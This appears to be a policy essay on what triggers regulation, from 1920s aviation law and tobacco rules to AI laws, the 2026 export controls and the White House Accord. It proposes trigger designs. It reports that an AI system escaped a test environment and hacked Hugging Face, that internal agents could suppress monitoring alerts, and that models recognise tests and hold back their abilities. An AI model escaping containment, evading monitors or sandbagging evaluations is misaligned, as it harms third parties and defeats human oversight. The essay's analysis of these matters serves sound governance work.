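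Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr.*, the first regulations followed on December 31. They required licenses for pilots and for aircraft flying between states, with a $500 fine for failing to apply. This ended the federal wait five years after the petition. The crash at most triggered the law, since it involved a military airship, which the new rules did not cover, and the industry had made its request much earlier.

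Companies also influenced what the rules said. William MacCracken, a lawyer who wrote much of the House bill, had been general counsel of an airmail company he helped organize, the FAA notes. He then became the first regulator. A few years later, aircraft makers with poor sales asked the government to let student pilots take lessons without a permit or medical examination, Time's *Aeronautics* reported. The makers had wanted rules that would attract customers, but this requirement was deterring them.

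Existing rules can also help an industry resist stricter ones. After an airliner crashed in New Mexico in 1929, one of the state's senators proposed a study of aviation regulation. Time's *Aeronautics* (1929) reported that Senator Hiram Bingham, who had sponsored the Senate's version of the 1926 law, opposed the study, arguing that MacCracken had done the job well.

### When firms want rules

Companies are most likely to seek rules to build trust when customers cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one. In 2008 a Chinese company sold baby formula contaminated with the chemical melamine, and thousands of babies went to the hospital. An inspector who stopped that company would also have helped careful dairies, since many Chinese parents still prefer foreign milk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how one firm's failure can damage a whole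 industry for years.

A company may also want rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA power over tobacco. Its main rivals opposed the law because they feared that limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris's leading brand, Marlboro. Airlines similarly approached the government about the rules that became the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, according to EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*. The act let a federal agency decide which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge.

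The details of a request help to separate these motives, though one request can serve all three. A company that wants trust should accept independent inspection, because few people are reassured by promises that nobody checks. Objections from small firms and newcomers suggest that the rule would bind rivals, and a demand for preemption suggests that the company wants to escape local law.

### How waiting resumes

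A wait can start again if a court strikes down the binding rule that ended it. The length of the new wait depends on why the agency lost. An agency that explained its rule badly can write a better explanation, but if it lacked the power to make the rule, only Congress can grant that power. Courts struck down FDA rules on cigarettes in 2000 and laboratory tests in 2025 because the agency lacked the power to make them.

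Constitutional objections are even harder to overcome, because Congress cannot remove them with an ordinary law. The 2009 tobacco law also provided for picture warnings on cigarette packs. The FDA chose nine pictures in 2011, the tobacco companies argued that printing them would violate their right to free speech, and an appeals court struck the pictures down in 2012. The agency issued a new set in 2020. The companies sued again and were still winning postponements in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

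Repeal can leave a regulator worse off than before it acted. In November 2000 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a rule on injuries from repetitive or awkward work. Four months later Congress repealed it under the Congressional Review Act, which also forbids an agency to reissue a repealed rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. The agency has never replaced the rule.

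The government can also leave a rule in place and not enforce it. In 2005 Congress passed the REAL ID Act, which required federal agencies to reject driver's licenses that did not meet new security standards. The first deadline was in 2008. Sylvester (2024) notes in *Compelling Compliance* that the government kept postponing enforcement, eventually until May 2025.

Non-enforcement is hard to challenge in court. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, explains that the Supreme Court lets people sue over specific actions an agency has failed to take, but not over its general enforcement priorities. A court can therefore order an agency to write an overdue rule more easily than it can make the agency enforce one.

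## What has moved AI regulation so far

The European Union and California have stopped waiting to regulate general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the US federal government is still waiting. Companies could sell the models during the wait, so the public bore the risk of delay. All three laws date from 2024 and 2025, before an AI system had broken into another company. The more alarming incidents of 2026 have led mostly to voluntary promises.

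### ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft banned a few uses of AI, set strict duties for others, such as screening job applicants, and left most alone. Because it sorted AI by use, it had no obvious category for a model that customers could put to thousands of uses its maker had not chosen.

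EU governments had noticed this gap before ChatGPT. Their joint position, which they adopted six days after the launch, already covered general-purpose systems, mainly by extending the duties for high-risk uses to them. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for separate duties on the makers of the underlying models. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead, and negotiators compromised in December. The Act became law in 2024, and the model rules have applied since August 2025.

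The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Regulators responded to how widely ChatGPT was used, which by one estimate reached 100 million monthly users within two months. No accident or lawsuit had forced them to act. The FDA had reacted similarly when genetic tests were about to go on sale at Walgreens. ChatGPT probably led the EU to add separate duties for model makers to its AI Act, since the member governments' earlier text had no such duties, but the EU had already decided to regulate AI. China also moved quickly, publishing draft rules for generative AI services in April 2023 and final ones in July.

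Other governments have been slower to impose binding rules on developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen countries that have no leading developer of their own. Only 22 percent of the provisions in the study were in binding law, and outside the EU none of these governments required developers to evaluate their models.

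It is unclear whether the EU's rules will spread. Schwab and colleagues report the argument that a company can give European customers full documentation and everyone else less, without changing the model. The counterargument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and maintaining a separate model for each market would be expensive.

### California and New York

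In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. But he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur," and asked a group of academics for advice.

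The June 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. It argued that policymakers should look beyond observed harm to evidence such as simulations, the history of other industries and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, had introduced a narrower one, SB 53, in January 2025. He added disclosure and incident reporting after the experts published their report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report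 critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't include the vetoed bill's audit and shutdown requirements.

The expert report probably explains much of what the law contains, but the legislature had wanted a law before the experts began work. The report also acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are, so it was not a scientific consensus about harm. Companies had less to object to the second time. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*), so the law made an existing practice mandatory.

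Schwab and colleagues cite an analysis by Gomez and others that found gaps in SB 53's reporting rules. Developers don't have to report near misses, and the law has no provision for combining related incidents that are each too small to count. Reports of near misses led the FAA to require registration of hobby drones.

New York's legislature passed the stricter RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to largely match California's law, although New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The second state to require fire-safe cigarettes also mostly copied the first.

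One AI law did follow a death. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She then campaigned for a California bill on companion chatbots, which Newsom signed in October 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. These requirements closely match the details of the case, so her son's death is a likely cause of the law, along with other deaths that families had made public by then.

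### The June order and the export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic voluntarily limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

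On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave three agencies 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking skills, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies would also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for such models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating leading models before release. The order created no licensing requirement, and Just Security, a law journal, argued that it could not lawfully have created one without an existing statutory power or a new law.

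Ten days later the government used a statutory power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

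The evidence behind the letter is in dispute. A US company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

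The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards against the technique. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Amazon researchers found the technique. By the strict test, the letter did not end the federal wait, because it bound only one company for 18 days. The Madison River decree similarly bound only one telephone company.

It also rested on uncertain authority. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over such access. Within weeks one of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The FCC and the FDA had earlier lost their rules after trying to stretch old statutes to cover new products.

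The letter also affected companies that had not received it. On June 26 another developer, which Sobhan (2026) identifies as OpenAI in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, announced that it was releasing its new models, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both conclude that the voluntary scheme works as compulsory licensing, although the two think tanks rarely agree. Their description of the effect is persuasive, but a company that declined to take part would break no published rule. The scheme resembles the agency threats that Wu defended, and companies could see from the June 12 letter what might follow a refusal.

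An industry that receives the kind of threat Wu describes at least learns what conduct the agency expects. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Advocacy groups asked the president in September to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in and the White House Accord

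On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In August METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack, mostly, it appears, to learn how the test was scored.

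It was the closest AI has come to a focusing event, because it was sudden, harmful, widely reported and easy to trace to one company. State attorneys general demanded explanations from OpenAI. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting with power to investigate.

The federal response came on September 29, ten weeks after the disclosure, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and that Trump called "morally binding". Basu presents it as Washington's answer to a run of AI safety failures. That is plausible, but the administration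 already preferred voluntary measures before the failures, and that preference better explains why the response was voluntary.

The Accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those the companies agreed to in December:

| Date | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
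| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance |

The Accord sets a deadline for companies to hire auditors but none for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline without an auditor examining any models. The pledges are also voluntary, so the Accord is soft law and the federal wait-and-see period continues.

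Breaking a promise could still cost a company money under general law, as it did Facebook in 2019. California now argues that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. A company that announces an audit and never carries it out would risk a similar claim.

### The proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, when the newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

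- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

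The liability clause closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, which probably influenced it or at least helped win support for it. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. A bipartisan draft from June would have temporarily overridden some of those laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Congress passes any of these proposals with a clause overriding state law, that would suggest it was responding to the companies' request.

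### Binding and voluntary steps

| Step | Legal force | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models, 2024 | Binding since August 2025 | Fast spread of ChatGPT, with a bill already pending |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Binding since January 2026 | A vetoed bill and an expert report |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Binding from January 2027 | California's law |
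| Executive order, June 2, 2026 | Voluntary for companies | Evidence of models' hacking ability |
| Commerce Department letter, June 12, 2026 | Bound Anthropic for 18 days | A reported way around safeguards |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | The Hugging Face break-in and other failures |

The mildest signals led to the broadest binding rules. The EU and California had drafts under way and legislators who supported them. The US administration had made opposition to AI regulation central to its policy, as Axios' *AI+ Government* notes, so it responded to each event with a separate intervention or a pledge. A change in who holds power could matter more than the next incident, as it did for crash reporting and the law against genetic discrimination.

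### Incidents, suits, insurers and experts

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024, Schwab and colleagues note. But use of AI grew faster. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025 and 800 million that October, so incidents per user may well have fallen. The count doesn't adjust for this growth, and it relies mostly on press reports, which increase when journalists take an interest. The FAA's counts of drone sightings had the same two problems.

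State lawsuits over AI have come early by historical standards. On June 1, 2026, Florida announced the first state suit against OpenAI, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. That was three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, whereas the first state suit against the tobacco industry came 40 years after the first smoker's suit. By mid-November at least eight states were suing over harm to children and dangerous advice. The states' recent experience of suing social media companies on behalf of children probably helped them sue sooner.

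California's suit of November 16 is different because it concerns the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state began investigating after the attack, which it calls "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

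Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including an October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Companies have a reason to publish fewer safety findings if those findings can be quoted in a complaint against them, which strengthens the case for mandatory disclosure. A win for California would bind only OpenAI.

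Insurers have started to exclude AI. The Insurance Services Office, which wrote the 2006 virus clause and the 2015 drone clauses, issued optional AI exclusions for general liability policies that took effect in January 2026. One excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A second excludes only harms such as defamation, and a third applies to product liability cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to apply them.

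An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a single AI fault that caused 10,000 losses at once. The clauses came too late to have prompted the laws in Europe, California or New York. No legislature has since passed a law in response to them, probably because companies can keep using AI without the cover.

Expert opinion is better organized than it was for drones or automated cars. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated its advisory panel. In the report's discussion of the "evidence dilemma", Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but they make no policy recommendations.

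The experts agree on the state of the evidence. They regard some harms, such as fraud and fake intimate images, as well documented and others as uncertain but possibly severe. The 1985 ozone assessment gave treaty negotiators a similar shared account of the evidence, but AI policymakers have no equivalent negotiation. An annual report also goes out of date quickly. This one came out in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers.

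### Capability tests as a fifth signal

A capability test can show that a model is able to break into a network before anyone has used it to do so. None of the four earlier cases relied on tests of what a technology could do at its most dangerous. Germany's removal test measured how companies behaved, and crash reports record harm that has already happened.

Such tests have already changed what companies release. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The June order went further and made a test score the criterion for federal attention. The June 12 letter followed a demonstration, with no known victim. The Trump administration lifted the restrictions 18 days later after more evidence of the same kind, which is unusually fast for regulators responding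 to new facts. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick citing a new evaluation of the models' risks.

So the executive branch now uses tests as a signal. Legislators have used them less, although all three proposals in Congress include evaluations. In the countries Schwab and colleagues studied, most government bodies that test models have no power to act on what they find.

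The June episode also showed how easily people can dispute a test. Officials thought it revealed a way around a dangerous model's safeguards, while Anthropic considered it a routine request to find and fix bugs. Running the same request on rival models would have helped settle the dispute, because a weakness that every model shares is a poor reason to withdraw only one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the real motive was the administration's long feud with Anthropic over military use of its models. The government did not publish the letter, and the benchmarks under the executive order are classified, so outsiders cannot easily check either explanation.

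The tests are getting less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. Finding no dangerous ability is therefore weaker evidence than finding one. A model that fails to break into a network, for example, may have been holding back.

Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to predict, as it did at Hugging Face. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, disclosed nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people.

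## How to choose a trigger for AI regulation

A trigger can commit officials in advance, but only if it is complete. The imaginary statute on electric scooters had an indicator (reported fires per million sold), a threshold (twenty) and a required response (a proposed rule within six months), but it lacked three other parts. It did not say who would count the fires, so the manufacturers would probably do it. It set no consequence if the agency missed the deadline. It also had no expiry date, so it would still apply after the batteries had changed completely.

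### What existing AI devices leave out

AI laws and company policies already fill some of these parts.

| Part | EU training-compute threshold | California's incident reporting | Companies' if-then commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Calculations used to train a model | Critical safety incidents | Dangerous abilities, such as hacking |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | One incident | Varies by company, mostly in words |
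| Who measures | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Required response | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | A report to the state, normally within 15 days | Stronger safeguards or, in some policies, a halt |
| If officials do nothing | The developer's duties still apply | Nothing further happens | Officials have no role |
| Expiry | None, but officials can change the number | None | None, but the company can rewrite it |

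The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate the number of calculations before training starts. Nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, or its effect on the public until people use it. Bommasani and colleagues add that the data center's operator may be able to check the figure.

A fixed computation threshold goes out of date, though. The computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), while the EU's threshold stays the same until officials change it. Some researchers want to raise it to 10²⁶, but at that pace training computation grows tenfold in about 20 months, so the new threshold would soon be as dated as the old one. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models should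 rise as training runs grow, but one meant to cover dangerous abilities should probably fall, because better methods let developers get more ability from the same amount of computation.

Ansari (2026, *Beyond Training*) points out that none of the compute thresholds counts computation after training. A developer can get better results from a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would need 10²⁶ calculations in training might need only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold, if the model does more computation afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute works best as an easy first filter for picking out developers that deserve a closer look.

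Incident reporting supplies an indicator but almost nothing else that a trigger needs. Kwon and Casper (2026) found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that neither California nor New York can independently check what developers report. Both states' laws cover models that a company uses only internally, but they leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, so the developer largely decides when its internal use counts.

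If-then commitments look most like real triggers. In these, a company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability. By a 2025 count from the evaluator METR, nine of twelve published company policies set such thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The wording varies a great deal. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies on hacking. OpenAI's lower threshold is based on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", while Google DeepMind's is based on the result, "additional expected harm at severe scale". A single model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not the other's. Anthropic's policy listed hacking as a concern without setting a threshold until February 2026, when the company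 dropped the category. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody, including any government, has published a single authoritative set of thresholds, although the 2024 AI summit in Seoul made that a goal.

Companies also tend to weaken their commitments over time. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the companies' safety policies and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed one. In their own accounts, the companies did not clearly identify 64 percent of the significant changes, and did not mention 30 percent at all. The share not clearly identified was higher for weakened commitments (70 percent) than for strengthened ones (52 percent). A language model did the first round of coding and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of it, so the exact percentages are uncertain. California and the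 EU both require companies to justify revisions, but Zhu argues that readers also need a list of what changed.

### A count or a rate

The FAA's drone figures show how much the choice of indicator matters. Suppose the agency had promised in early 2014 to act once it received 50 reports of unsafe flying in a month. It would have had to act in February 2015, when exactly 50 arrived, ten months before the registration rule. The agency would have reached a threshold of 40 in September 2014, fifteen months before the rule, and a threshold of 100 in June 2015, six months before.

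A trigger based on reports per drone might never have fired. The FAA estimated that hobbyists flew 200,000 drones in 2014. If every drone stayed in use, the agency's sales forecast for 2015 would bring the total to about 1.0 million by the end of September and 1.8 million by the end of the year.

| | 2014 | 2015, to December 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 238 | 1,133 |
| Drones in use | 200,000 | 1.0 to 1.8 million |
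| Reports per 1,000 drones | 1.2 | 1.1 to 0.6 |

The number of reports grew almost fivefold, but the rate stayed level or fell if every drone stayed in use. That is probably too high a count. If half the new drones had broken or been put away, the 2015 rate would be between 1.1 and 1.9, so it might have risen by half. People also fly some drones more often than others, and nobody recorded flying hours.

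A rate measures how dangerous each use is, and a count measures the total danger. An airline pilot has more reason to care about the count, because the number of drones near the runway determines the chance of hitting one. Someone deciding whether to buy a drone has more reason to care about the rate.

AI regulators need both count and rate triggers, for different harms. Suppose AI agents carry out ten million tasks in one year and cause one serious security incident. The next year they carry out a billion tasks and cause 50 incidents. The agents have become safer per task, since the incident rate has halved. But if one incident in a thousand turns into a disaster, the chance of a disaster that year has risen from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. A count is the better trigger for incidents that could spread far beyond the people who chose to use the system. A rate is better for common and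 limited harms, such as bad medical advice, because a count of those would mostly track the product's popularity.

Calculating an incident rate also requires a measure of total use, which only the companies have for AI. The federal crash reports for automated cars lack such a measure. An AI reporting law could avoid this gap by requiring companies to report the number of tasks or hours of agent use along with incidents.

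### Testing triggers on the four cases

Four simple triggers can be tested against rules that regulators eventually adopted: the first death publicly linked to the technology, the first jury award of more than $1 million for harm it caused, insurers issuing standard exclusions, and an official expert body warning that safety or oversight is inadequate.

| Rule | First death | Jury award | Insurers' exclusions | Expert warning |
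|---|---|---|---|---|
| US registration of hobby drones, December 2015 | None listed by the FAA | No | June 2015, 6 months before | No, analysts disagreed |
| US crash reporting for automated cars, June 2021 | May 2016, 5 years before | August 2025, 4 years after | No | Late 2019, about 18 months before |
| US rules for consumer genetic tests, February 2015 | No | No | No | 2000, about 15 years before |
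| UK Online Safety Act, October 2023 | November 2017, 6 years before | March 2026 (US), 2 years after | No | By May 2023 (US), 5 months before |

Expert warnings worked best as triggers, coming before the rule in three of the four cases. Jury awards never came in time, but if the trigger had also counted settlements, the Burlington Northern settlement would have set it off six years before the 2008 law on genetic discrimination.

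Some of these results make the trigger look better than it is. Insurers' drone exclusions mainly settled whether a drone counted as an aircraft, so the trigger would have fired at a useful time but for the wrong reason. The 2000 warning about genetic tests came years before the main consumer kits went on sale. But the same advice covered tests laboratories develop for their own use, which still have no such rule in force, so an early warning is of little use unless someone acts on it.

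It can also take years to establish a technology's role in a death. When Molly Russell died, no official knew what she had been looking at on Instagram. A trigger that waited for the coroner's finding would have fired 13 months before the Online Safety Act, rather than six years before it. A death trigger therefore needs to specify who decides whether the technology was responsible, and how quickly.

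A more basic limit of the table is that its triggers were designed after the events, when anyone could pick a threshold that would have worked. All four cases also ended in a rule, so the table cannot show how often the same triggers would have fired for a technology that turned out to be harmless.

### Candidates for AI

Verified results from capability tests are the best candidate for the gravest harms, because they can come before anyone is hurt. The hard part is deciding which result is bad enough. Anterola and colleagues suggest translating the companies' different wordings into expected harm:

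expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success

Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 serious hacking attempts a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected harm is $500 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises by $1 billion, to $1.5 billion. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a factor for how widely people can use the model. If only vetted customers have access and the factor is 0.2, the model adds $200 million. If anyone can download the model and the factor is 2, it adds $2 billion. So the same model could be acceptable under one form of release but not another.

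The calculation is useful for debating where to put a threshold, but it would make a poor trigger by itself. Anterola and colleagues call their own figures illustrative, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to set a number. An auditor can check whether a model completed a test much more easily than predict whether criminals will make 1,000 attempts next year. A complete trigger for hacking ability might therefore look like this.

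| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Whether the model can break into a simulated company network without help |
| Threshold | One success in ten attempts, or signs that the model held back |
| Who measures | A government institute, which runs the same test on rival models |
| Required response | Only vetted users get access, starting within 14 days |
| If no one acts | The limits stay until the agency publishes a decision |
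| Expiry | Two years, unless the agency renews the trigger with an updated test |

Anthropic's Mythos Preview would probably have met this threshold in April 2026, and the response it triggers is close to what the company did voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognize tests, so the threshold includes signs that a model is holding back.

The test should come before internal use as well as before release. Kwon and Casper describe how companies run internal versions of their models with fewer safeguards and more access, including permission to change code and start training runs. One federal bill they examined could be enforced only once a company released a system to outsiders. A trigger written that way would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

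Serious incidents make a good second trigger because they can reveal dangers that no tester thought to look for. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow list of reportable harms and widening it later, since regulators can miss important reports among trivial ones. The list should include near misses, which California's law leaves out. A single confirmed case of an agent breaking out of a test environment could trigger an investigation, while a rise in the rate of limited harms could prompt a product review.

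A failed voluntary commitment is the easiest trigger to agree on, because the company has already said what it should do. Germany's removal test came close to this, but the justice minister never named a passing score. Congress could build a similar trigger on the White House Accord by making an audit compulsory for any company that has not completed one by a certain date. Zhu's findings suggest judging a company against the text on the day it made the promise, because it may have rewritten the promise since. But this trigger measures whether a company kept its word, not how dangerous its models are, so a company that promised little would pass easily.

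Insurers' exclusions are the weakest candidate. Standard AI exclusions took effect in January 2026, so a trigger based on them would already have fired, and regulators would learn little from it about which AI systems are dangerous. The exclusions could reasonably trigger an inquiry in which insurers explain which losses they fear and at what price they would cover them.

Expert warnings did well on the older cases, so a standing expert panel with the right to demand an answer is also worth including. The EU has a similar panel, which can alert officials to a model that may pose systemic risk even if it falls below every numerical threshold. A legislature could add a deadline for the agency to publish its reply.

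### Gaming, silence and false alarms

Companies will try to avoid crossing any threshold that triggers regulation. Banks did this with their capital rules, which require them to hold capital in proportion to their assets, weighted by risk. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, recounts that banks lowered the weighted figure by choosing favorable assumptions for their own models. Regulators responded by requiring a bank's figure to be at least 72.5 percent of the standard calculation. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes a similar safeguard for AI, with developers publishing their own risk score next to a standard one and outside auditors checking both.

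Mehta also proposes combining two kinds of indicator. Averages over recent weeks or months would set the normal level of safeguards, because a company gains little from timing one release when the measure is an average. A test result above a declared threshold would tighten the safeguards immediately.

Under-reporting is harder to fix, because a company that hides incidents looks the same as a safe one. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines, and an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether they were covered. Few showed any sign of complying with that rule. One remedy is to let users report too, so that officials can compare the two sets of reports. Another is to protect people who come forward. American pilots and air traffic controllers, for example, can report safety problems confidentially to NASA,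 which does not enforce aviation rules. A law could also require developers to report when they had no incidents, so that silence would be a violation.

Politicians can also override a trigger. A 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but President Trump revoked it. A statute is harder to undo, and it can include a default rule that takes effect if an agency misses its deadline, so that officials can't prevent regulation by quietly doing nothing. Mehta prefers guided discretion, a gentler method used in banking. Regulators publish a standard measure of how fast credit is growing relative to the economy, and officials may depart from what it suggests but must explain why in public. This would suit indicators that are still crude. For a test result as clear as a break-in, a default is safer because officials under pressure can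 find an explanation for not acting.

Officials may also abuse a trigger. Mehta warns that a government could use safety reports to spy on companies or punish those out of favor. He proposes limits on how officials may use the reports, court review, and an expiry date that makes the legislature vote again. The dispute over the evidence and motive behind the June 2026 letter to Anthropic shows why published tests and a right of appeal matter.

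False alarms are unavoidable when the danger is rare. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. Banning a model after every alarm would be very expensive, but a second test and a few weeks of restricted access would be tolerable. The law could reserve longer restrictions for models that fail again.

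### Building capacity before a trigger fires

Some critics oppose fixed triggers. Mittelsteadt (2024) argues in *Shaping the AI Revolution* that rules focused on current technology soon become outdated, while society's view of fraud or theft changes slowly. The paper therefore recommends that governments regulate conduct rather than models, and invest in flexible agencies and better measurement. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, supports the claim about outdated rules. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

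Laws against bad conduct, however, mostly punish people after the harm, so they are little use against a first accident too large to learn from. Mehta notes that a central bank can supply emergency money in a financial crisis, but nobody has an equivalent tool for an AI system that spreads out of control. Triggers based on accidents or lawsuits also fail here because they require the disaster to happen first. A capability test could give warning in time, but only if the government is ready to act on it.

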